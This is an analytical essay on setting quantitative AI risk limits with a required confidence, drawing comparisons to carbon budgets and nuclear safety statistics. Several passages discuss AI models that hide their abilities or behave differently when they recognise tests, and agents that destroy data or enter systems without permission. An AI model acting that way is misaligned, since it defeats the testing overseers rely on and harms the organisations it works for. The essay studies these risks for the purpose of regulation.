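*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. It is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A prosecutor could more easily show that a company had broken a numerical limit than that its risks were not "sufficiently minimized", which gives companies a reason to prefer vague wording.

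### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of these frameworks so far. They scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

Anthropic had the highest total, with 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, with 8. The median was 18 percent. The team also calculated what an imaginary company would score if it matched the best existing practice on every criterion:

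| Area | Median company | Best existing practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Setting a risk limit falls under risk analysis, the last of these areas, where even the best practices combined earn only 39 percent. Companies have much less to copy from each other there than in governance, where a weak company could improve a great deal by copying its competitors.

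The criteria include a company's risk tolerance, defined as the maximum risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. Many of their thresholds used subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for wanting companies to state their risk tolerance as an explicit figure. First, a company's choice of safeguards already implies a tolerance, but outsiders can hardly examine it if it is unstated. Second, a stated figure makes it visible when a company later relaxes its standards. The researchers found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Several companies also measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry.

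The study scores what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do, and the scores depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. The benchmark comes from an earlier framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study. Someone who thinks numerical limits are premature for AI would have chosen other criteria. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since the study appeared, so its score of 34 percent applies to an older version. The finding on risk tolerance is more reliable than the total scores, because anyone can check that the frameworks state no probability.

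A standard written in words rather than numbers can work if someone independent decides what the words mean. According to Behrens and Özcan, British nuclear operators must reduce risk to the lowest level that is economically and technically feasible, and numerical limits matter less than in the United States. A government regulator judges each plant separately. AI companies use similarly open-ended language, but they mostly judge for themselves whether they have met their standards.

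### Acceptance criteria and uncertainty as open problems

The missing numbers are partly a research problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes what remains unsolved for frontier AI at each stage of conventional risk management. An organisation normally decides at the planning stage how much risk is acceptable, before it has identified or measured any particular risk. Later it compares its risk estimates with those criteria and reduces the risk until it meets them. If the criteria are only adjectives, the organisation has no clear point at which to stop reducing the risk.

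Ziosi and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to rapid technological change, which has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. They add that some safety practices emerging in AI companies fit poorly with established risk management, or may even undermine it. Most existing AI standards date from before general-purpose systems and were designed for narrow products with a known use. Nobody can list everything people might try to do with a general-purpose model in the way that an engineer can list how a braking system might fail.

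The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, which draws on a meeting of 22 experts, deals more directly with uncertainty. Researchers who study catastrophic AI risks disagree about both the scenarios and the numbers to use in them. Most describe several scenarios or discuss their doubts in prose, and they seldom assign probabilities. Without probabilities, decision-makers can't tell which scenario deserves the most money.

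The paper traces the alternative to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which American nuclear experts broke a reactor accident down into smaller events, estimated the probability of each one, such as a failed valve or a human error, and combined these into a probability for the whole accident. This method works when engineers can name the possible failures beforehand, which is a poor assumption for AI. One adaptation the paper describes gives bands of risk instead of single figures and requires assessors to record their assumptions and uncertainties. Whether such estimates can ever support a reliable probability is disputed.

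### A network of probabilities for cyber risk

In their paper on cyber threats, Jackson and colleagues propose that thresholds be quantitative even though the risks are uncertain. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point is an uncertain fact or event and each arrow shows that one affects the probability of another. Doctors and engineers have long used such networks to diagnose diseases and faults.

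The inputs are results from benchmarks (standard tests of ability), red teaming (attempts by experts to misuse a model) and other evaluations, along with information about real attacks. The output is a structured estimate of risk that analysts can update when new evidence arrives. The worked example is phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords or money. It divides the effect of AI into parts, such as more convincing messages, better targeting, automated infrastructure and a larger volume of attacks, and also covers AI tools that help defenders.

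A small example with invented numbers shows how such a network functions. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a new model can personalise phishing messages as well as a skilled criminal. If it can, 12 percent of campaigns succeed, and if it can't, 4 percent do:

0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 4% = 8%

The developer then runs a test that capable models pass 90 percent of the time and less capable ones 20 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it really has the ability rises from 50 to 82 percent:

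0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

The estimated success rate of campaigns rises to about 10.5 percent if the model passes the test and drops to about 5 percent if it fails. The network therefore converts a test result, which companies can measure, into a change in estimated risk. A capability threshold does not include this conversion.

The result is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. Suppose experts think the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 20 percent, instead of exactly 12. The estimate of 10.5 percent after a passed test could then be anywhere from about 5.6 to 17 percent. If the risk limit were 15 percent, the model would meet it on the best estimate but might still exceed it. An analyst who reported only the 10.5 percent would be doing what climate scientists do when they hold most terms of the budget equation at their best estimates.

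Building a realistic network is much harder. If an event has ten possible causes, each present or absent, a complete table needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. The method's limitations, according to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, include the computing effort, the number of these probabilities, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts. Experts are well calibrated if things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. For rare catastrophes, there are few outcomes to check anyone's calibration against.

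The cyber proposal also does not set a risk limit. Jackson and colleagues offer a way to turn concerns into measurable quantities, but they deliberately do not name a single definitive threshold. Someone would still have to decide how much additional phishing is intolerable and how sure they must be that a model stays below that level.

### Confidence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues distinguish the usual arguments in safety cases for AI: the model lacks a dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The "strong argument" that Anthropic calls for is something of this kind.

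OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) on a frontier model. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for them. It acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

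A safety case normally ends in a plain statement, such as "the risk is acceptable", and a reader could reasonably ask how likely that statement is to be true. Even confidence in every step does not guarantee confidence in the conclusion. Suppose a case depends on five claims, for instance that the tests brought out the model's full ability, that the filters work, and that nobody can steal the model. Assessors are 95 percent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 77 percent:

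0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The chance is higher, up to 95 percent, if the claims tend to fail together, and could be as low as 75 percent if they tend to fail separately. An AI model that deliberately hid its abilities could undermine several claims at once, so assessors would need to know how the claims are connected as well as how strong each one is.

The calculation also assumes that the five claims are enough to establish the conclusion. If the case leaves out a way for the model to cause harm, all five claims could be true and the conclusion still false. Assessors can try to allow for this by lowering their overall figure, much as the IPCC widened its range for TCRE to cover processes its calculation had missed. For AI, they would have little evidence about how much to lower it.

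## How could an AI risk limit carry a required confidence, and where does the comparison fail?

Several writers have borrowed from climate policy to propose limits on AI. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 post on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, took the 2°C goal as its model and proposed that the largest training runs, the computations in which AI models learn, grow by no more than 58 percent a year. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposed tradable permits for computing power. Developers would need fewer permits if independent evaluators found their safeguards strong. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, a web page for organisations that delegate work to AI, would set a total acceptable level of AI risk and divide it among sectors, companies and systems.

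All three adopt the cap without the likelihood. The Delegation Risk Framework puts the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C at about 400 GtCO2 from 2023 but doesn't mention the chance of meeting that target. (The IPCC gave 400 GtCO2 for a 67 percent chance, counted from 2020.) *Governing the unprecedented*, an essay on what climate policy can teach AI safety, does identify the need to govern under uncertainty as common to both fields. Applying a required confidence to AI goes beyond what these works propose, so any flaws in that step shouldn't be attributed to them.

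### Four conditions for a carbon budget

Scientists can publish a carbon budget with a likelihood because they can measure the outcome, people control the quantity that causes it, the two are nearly proportional, and a trusted body assesses the evidence. AI meets these conditions unevenly:

| Condition | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A measured outcome | Global temperature | Some common harms, with gaps; no record of the worst |
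| A quantity people control | Tonnes of CO2 | Computing power |
| A nearly proportional link | About 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2 | None known |
| A body that assesses the evidence | The IPCC | An international report, but no agreed risk estimates |

Scientists know human-caused warming to within a few tenths of a degree, measured from a fixed baseline of 1850–1900. Records of harm from AI are much poorer. Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop paper that public lists of software flaws typically do not record whether AI played a part, and that estimates of the damage vary widely between sources. Researchers may also lose their baseline. To know how much AI adds to cybercrime, they need to know what criminals would achieve without it, and this becomes harder to observe as AI spreads into ordinary work.

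Computing power is arguably easier to control than CO2. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as detectable, quantifiable and excludable (suppliers can deny someone access), and notes that very few companies make the necessary chips. Cloud providers already bill for it by the hour. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an August 2026 essay by someone who has long worked on climate change, contrasts the climate's billions of emitters with the handful of companies that build the most advanced AI.

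The comparison fails because computing power is not tied to harm as closely as CO2 is to warming. A tonne of CO2 causes the same warming whoever emits it, but as Christoph himself writes, "Compute is not harm". Better algorithms also keep changing what a given amount of computing power can do. BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in early 2025 released a very capable model trained with surprisingly little computing power.

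The 2023 post tries to correct for this. If an innovation lets developers reach the same test score with a tenth of the computing power, the post multiplies the computing power of every training run that uses it by ten. That innovation would use up five years of the growth the target permits. Someone would have to measure the correction after each advance, which is like having to re-estimate TCRE because the atmosphere had started to behave differently.

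Even a perfect correction would connect computing power only to a model's ability, and harm also depends on attackers and their victims' defences. Climate scientists can use past warming to forecast future warming because warming is closely proportional to cumulative emissions. Without a similar relationship for AI, years of experience with weaker models may reveal little about a stronger one.

The last condition is the easiest to fix. Ziosi and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report as an effort to map what experts agree on, but AI has no counterpart to the IPCC's table of budgets and likelihoods. Jackson and colleagues want institutions that can maintain and update risk models. Governments could set up such institutions, though according to the climate essay, AI may move too fast for the decades of consensus-building that climate science had.

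Nobody can therefore calculate how much computing power the world may use for a 67 percent chance of avoiding a given harm. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" for a single AI system, which adds together maximum risks from its data, hardware and models and compares them with continually updated estimates. Unlike a carbon budget, which counts tonnes of CO2, this budget is a sum of estimated risks. A government that can't link computing power to harm needs to be able to measure the harm itself, or at least the failures that lead to it.

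### A probability about a probability

A warming limit is a temperature, and the likelihood describes how sure scientists are that warming will stay below it. An AI risk limit is already a probability, such as one failure in 10,000 tasks, so a required confidence would describe how sure assessors must be about a probability. For example, they might have to be 95 percent sure that the chance of failure is no more than 0.01 percent.

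A risk limit with a required confidence makes sense when something happens many times. If a jar holds a million beads and a few are red, the share of red beads is a fact about the jar, just as TCRE is a fact about the Earth. Someone who draws beads at random can become surer of that share with more draws. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) resembles the jar if it handles millions of similar tasks.

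Two agents with the same average risk can still be very different:

- Agent A certainly fails once in 10,000 tasks.
- Agent B has a 99 percent chance of never failing and a 1 percent chance of failing once in 100 tasks.

Suppose assessors know that agent A fails on 1 in 10,000 tasks, and believe that agent B has a 99 percent chance of never failing and a 1 percent chance of failing on 1 in 100 tasks. Given what they know, each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on its next task. Over a million tasks, agent A will fail about 100 times, while agent B will fail either never or about 10,000 times. Both satisfy a rule that requires 95 percent confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. The rule doesn't limit how high the failure rate may be in the remaining 5 percent of cases, just as a 67 percent carbon budget doesn't limit how far warming goes in the other third of cases.

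Separating risk from confidence is less useful for a catastrophe that could happen only once. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that an AI system poses no risk of catastrophe and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its risk is 1 percent. The total probability of catastrophe is 0.1 percent. If the decision is final, only that total matters. The split between risk and confidence matters when people can still test the system, because it shows how much they might learn. Koessler and colleagues treat how to handle uncertainty as a value judgement separate from how much risk to accept.

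### How many clean tests a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires

Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and testers run an agent on n independent tasks without seeing any failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95 percent confidence, testers need so many tasks that an agent at the limit would have only a 5 percent chance of passing them all. For any required confidence C:

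n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The table gives the number of tests for p = 1 in 10,000 and the chance that agents with different true failure rates will pass.

| Required confidence | Clean tests needed | Passes if true rate is 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,932 | 50% | 71% | 93% |
| 67% | 11,087 | 33% | 57% | 90% |
| 95% | 29,956 | 5% | 22% | 74% |

At 95 percent confidence, an agent twice as safe as the limit requires would still fail the test nearly four times out of five. A developer who wants to pass must therefore build an agent far safer than the limit requires, much as planners who want a high likelihood of staying below 2°C must aim well below it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends choosing the number of tests to control the risks of both passing an unsafe system and failing a safe one.

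Statisticians have known this calculation for decades, but current AI tests are far too small to apply it to rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed eight sets of test prompts, the largest with 2,100. If a model gives no harmful answers to those 2,100 prompts, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its rate of harmful answers is below 1 in 701. A model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would have an 81 percent chance of passing the same test. The sets are often large enough for common failures, since a limit of 1 in 100 requires 299 prompts with no harmful answers.

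The 95 percent describes the test procedure and isn't quite the probability that the agent is safe. Kaur's method shows the difference. Suppose someone thinks an agent's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000. After 29,956 clean tests, that person should be about 82 percent sure of the lower rate. Testers would need 92,097 clean tests to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the lower rate. The evidence is weaker than the 95 percent suggests because an agent with the lower rate would also often fail at least once in 29,956 tests.

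Kaur also offers a way to choose a standard of proof by comparing the harm of releasing an unsafe model with the harm of delaying a safe one. If 95 percent confidence that a model is safe is just enough to release it, an unsafe release must count as 19 times as bad as a needless delay (95 ÷ 5 = 19). If 67 percent is just enough, an unsafe release counts as only about twice as bad. Nobody seems to have justified the 66 percent chance of staying below 2°C in this way.

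American nuclear regulation has long used a limit with two percentages. In *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave guidance on simulating whether emergency cooling would protect a reactor that had lost its coolant. Under the usual "95/95" rule, engineers must be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of the possible outcomes stay within a safety limit, such as 1,200°C for the metal around the fuel. They can show this with 59 computer runs whose inputs vary at random, if all 59 stay within the limit. The formula is the same as for the agent, with p = 5 percent. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute introduced this method to the industry in the early 1990s, and covering 99 percent of outcomes with the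 same confidence takes 299 runs. The method can easily miss rare dangers. If one state in 100 is unsafe, as in an example from *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013), 59 runs will miss it 55 percent of the time. Pál and Makai add in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* that engineers who repeat the procedure may well get a higher worst result. In the reactor case, the 5 percent applies only after a rare accident has happened, so the overall risk is lower than 5 percent. An AI agent's failure rate has no such extra protection.

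### What a count of clean tests leaves out

Like the likelihood stated for a carbon budget, the 95 percent in this calculation covers only part of the uncertainty. It accounts for sampling error, the possibility that testers were lucky in the tasks they drew.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. But testers often write many prompts from one template, so a model that handles one of them will probably handle the rest. Kaur gives the standard correction for groups of 25 related prompts with a modest correlation of 0.1, which divides the number of tests by 3.4. By this rough correction, 29,956 tests count as about 8,800 independent ones, and the confidence falls from 95 to 59 percent. Testers would need about 102,000 tests without a failure to get back to 95 percent.

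The tests may also differ from real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions to chatbots, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. The test prompts may still resemble what real attackers write, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Finding no failures on one kind of task sets no upper limit on failures in another. To set one, testers need an argument connecting the two kinds of task, which more of the same tests would not supply.

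If a model might behave differently when it recognises a test, that limits how much confidence testing can provide. Suppose assessors see a 10 percent chance that a model recognises tests and hides its failures. Such a model would pass every test, so clean results can't reduce the 10 percent, and the assessors' overall confidence can't rise above 90 percent. Testing alone could then never satisfy a rule that required 95 percent confidence.

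Multiple safeguards alone do not solve this. Suppose an agent causes harm only if its training, a filter and a human reviewer all fail. If these failures are independent, the developer can multiply three modest failure rates to get a tiny one. But *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) explains that if the safeguards might all fail together, testing them separately gives no better guarantee than testing the whole system. The developer would still need tens of thousands of clean results.

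### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject the use of one kind of AI probability altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider the ways in which a forecaster could justify a probability of human extinction from AI to a sceptic:

- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI.
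- **Theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which nobody has such a model.
- **Personal judgement.** In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median among experienced forecasters was 0.38 percent.

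A forecaster's track record does not help to choose between these estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better.

They also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that a number based on someone's intuition does not provide one. They want governments to adopt policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development.

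The argument against the numbers is strong, but that last step doesn't follow from it. A reader commenting under the essay pointed out that if the estimates are unreliable, the authors cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer start from the same ignorance but see it as a cause for worry. They write that a bridge may collapse but will not kill a billion people, whereas leading AI developers themselves discuss human extinction. On this view, poor estimates are a reason to distrust assurances of safety.

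Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that assigning probabilities first requires a list of things that could happen, and nobody may have imagined some of the harms from advanced AI. They contrast this with climate science, which has defined and measurable outcomes such as temperature and sea level. A drug regulator likewise knows what liver damage is before asking how often a new drug causes it.

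Carpenter and colleagues' remedy is to have one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance experts estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, it gave insurers the street corner, wind speed and amount of radioactive material for an imaginary bomb in Atlanta and asked for their expected losses. Doing this for AI would move some harms from "unimagined" to "imagined", and might also calm exaggerated fears by showing how much would have to go wrong. They accept that it can't reveal every possibility.

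Testers can say something about frequent failures, even of kinds they have not thought of. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next task will produce a new kind of failure. Similarly, if nearly every animal in a wildlife survey belongs to a species already on the list, the next one probably will too.

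Li and colleagues' method gives an upper bound on that chance. Testers may check the bound after every task, because it is designed to hold whenever they decide to stop. An ordinary 95 percent test no longer gives 95 percent confidence if a developer repeats it until the agent passes. An agent at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing once, but a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

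They tried it on about 5,000 records of AI agents that write software, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, testers needed 3,045 sessions to be 95 percent confident that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 percent. If an AI model did most of the judging and testers verified only some of its verdicts, they needed 896 verified verdicts but 8,943 sessions. The method requires sessions that represent real use or differ from it in a known way. It also counts a trivial new error the same as a disastrous one. The 10 percent threshold is a thousand times looser than 1 in 10,000.

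Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore weakest where failures are common enough to count. Software agents fail every day, and fraud and phishing leave victims and losses. Researchers have begun to build risk models for cyberattacks from test results, past incidents and expert estimates, though the incident records are incomplete. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to this kind of measurement, and they consider forecasts of AI's test results and economic effects useful because events can prove them right or wrong.

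Their objection holds for human extinction and for loss of control over AI, for which Ziosi and colleagues note there are no relevant historical data. It probably also holds for a new kind of biological weapon. For these harms, both the risk estimate and the confidence attached to it would be guesses. Governments could still restrict dangerous abilities or require safeguards, but they should not present such rules as if someone had shown with 95 percent confidence that the risk was below a limit. Some experts pointed out in the OECD article on risk thresholds that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss numerical limits for it. The objection may therefore apply to fewer harms as evidence improves.

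### A draft limit

The limit below applies to AI agents that work inside companies' computer systems. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Clause | Draft |
|---|---|
| Harm | During a task, the agent permanently destroys data, discloses confidential data or enters a system without permission |
| Rate | At most 1 task in 10,000, and at most 1,000 expected incidents a year per developer |
| Required confidence | 95 percent |
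| Uncertainties covered | Sampling error, related tests, misjudged results, differences between tests and real use, and agents that behave differently when tested |
| Who decides | Parliament sets the harm, the rate and the confidence; an independent scientific panel designs the tests and estimates the uncertainties |
| Revision | Every year and with every new version; the failure rate in tests may never exceed 1 in 25,000 |
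| If the developer cannot show compliance | A person must approve every action that could cause the harm |

Companies can count these harmful incidents in their own records, as scientists can measure temperature. If an agent performs ten million tasks a year at the permitted rate, about 80 incidents should occur each month, so a badly wrong estimate would soon become obvious. The clause avoids words like "severe", which AI companies' frameworks often leave undefined. It does not cover catastrophes, so complying with it provides no evidence about how likely they are.

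A limit on the failure rate alone would be a poor substitute for a budget because it doesn't cap the total number of incidents. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks causes 100 incidents a day if it performs a million tasks a day. Carbon budgets limit total emissions because the total determines the warming, so the draft also limits yearly incidents. At ten million tasks a year, both limits allow 1,000 incidents. At 100 million, the developer must show a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to meet the yearly limit, which takes ten times as many tests without a failure.

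The yearly limit applies to each developer separately, so ten developers could together cause 10,000 incidents. A limit for the whole industry would prevent this, but someone would have to choose how to divide it among developers. In Germany, the equivalent choice affected the carbon budget more than the choice of likelihood did.

As calculated above, requiring 95 percent confidence that an agent is safe means treating the release of an unsafe agent as 19 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Parliament might prefer another ratio, but it should publish its reason for choosing it. The 66 percent standard for 2°C spread largely without a published reason.

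A confidence of 95 percent leaves a 5 percent chance of error, which all the listed uncertainties must share. The panel could allow 1 percentage point for sampling error (including related tests), 1 for misjudged results, 1 for differences between tests and real use, and 2 for agents that behave differently when tested. Li and colleagues divide their permitted error in a similar way when an AI model does the judging. With only 1 point for sampling error, the developer needs about 46,050 independent clean tests instead of 29,956.

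Most of these allowances would be judgements, as the IPCC's range for TCRE partly is. Writing them down would still prevent readers from mistaking a likelihood that covers one uncertainty for the overall chance of success, which is easy to do with carbon budgets. If the panel put the chance that the agent was hiding failures at 10 percent, the developer could not comply by running more tests and would have to offer other evidence.

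The European Union's Code of Practice already contains a similar requirement. Ziosi and colleagues report that its signatories must add a safety margin to allow for weak tests, failing safeguards and later improvements in a model's abilities, but that companies' frameworks often omit one.

Governments left the likelihoods for 2°C and 1.5°C to analysts, so the draft has parliament decide the questions of value. The panel will still not be neutral in every respect. Asayama (2021) argues that the IPCC, while presenting itself as neutral on policy, has steered public debate through ideas such as the temperature threshold and the carbon budget. The panel should therefore publish results for several levels of confidence, including some stricter than the one parliament chose.

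**Revision.** Better evidence would loosen the limit if the draft contained only a rate and a confidence. The table shows how many failures a developer could have and still be 95 percent confident, counting sampling error alone, that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000:

| Tests | Failures allowed | Highest failure rate allowed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 1 in 25,000 |
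| 300,000 | 20 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 83 | About 1 in 12,000 |

A developer who ran a million tests could release an agent that failed twice as often as one that barely passed after 100,000, even though parliament had changed nothing. Lamboll and Rogelj would prevent this kind of drift for 2°C by fixing the median warming. The draft likewise fixes the highest failure rate in tests at 1 in 25,000, because every incident harms someone even when the rate is below the limit. The Delegation Risk Framework has a broader rule that nobody may loosen a risk budget without justification.

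Revisions will have to be more frequent than for the climate. TCRE stays the same from year to year even when estimates of it change, but a new version of an agent may have a very different failure rate, so old test results soon go out of date. The panel should publish the cause of each change, as climate researchers now do. It should also explain that 1 in 10,000 is not a sharp line between safe and dangerous agents. The climate essay describes how people came to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge, so campaigners struggled to explain why efforts still mattered after a year above it.

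In Germany, an inconclusive finding on emissions left the government with no duty to act. Under the draft, an inconclusive result has the same consequence as a failed test, because the developer has to prove compliance. That consequence also takes effect at once, whereas German law now requires a second adverse finding.

Requiring human approval would make an agent slower and more expensive without shutting it down. People may approve actions carelessly, so the panel would have to keep counting incidents while approval is required. A harsher penalty might deter developers more, but governments might never impose it, just as no government has stopped emissions because its carbon budget was negative.
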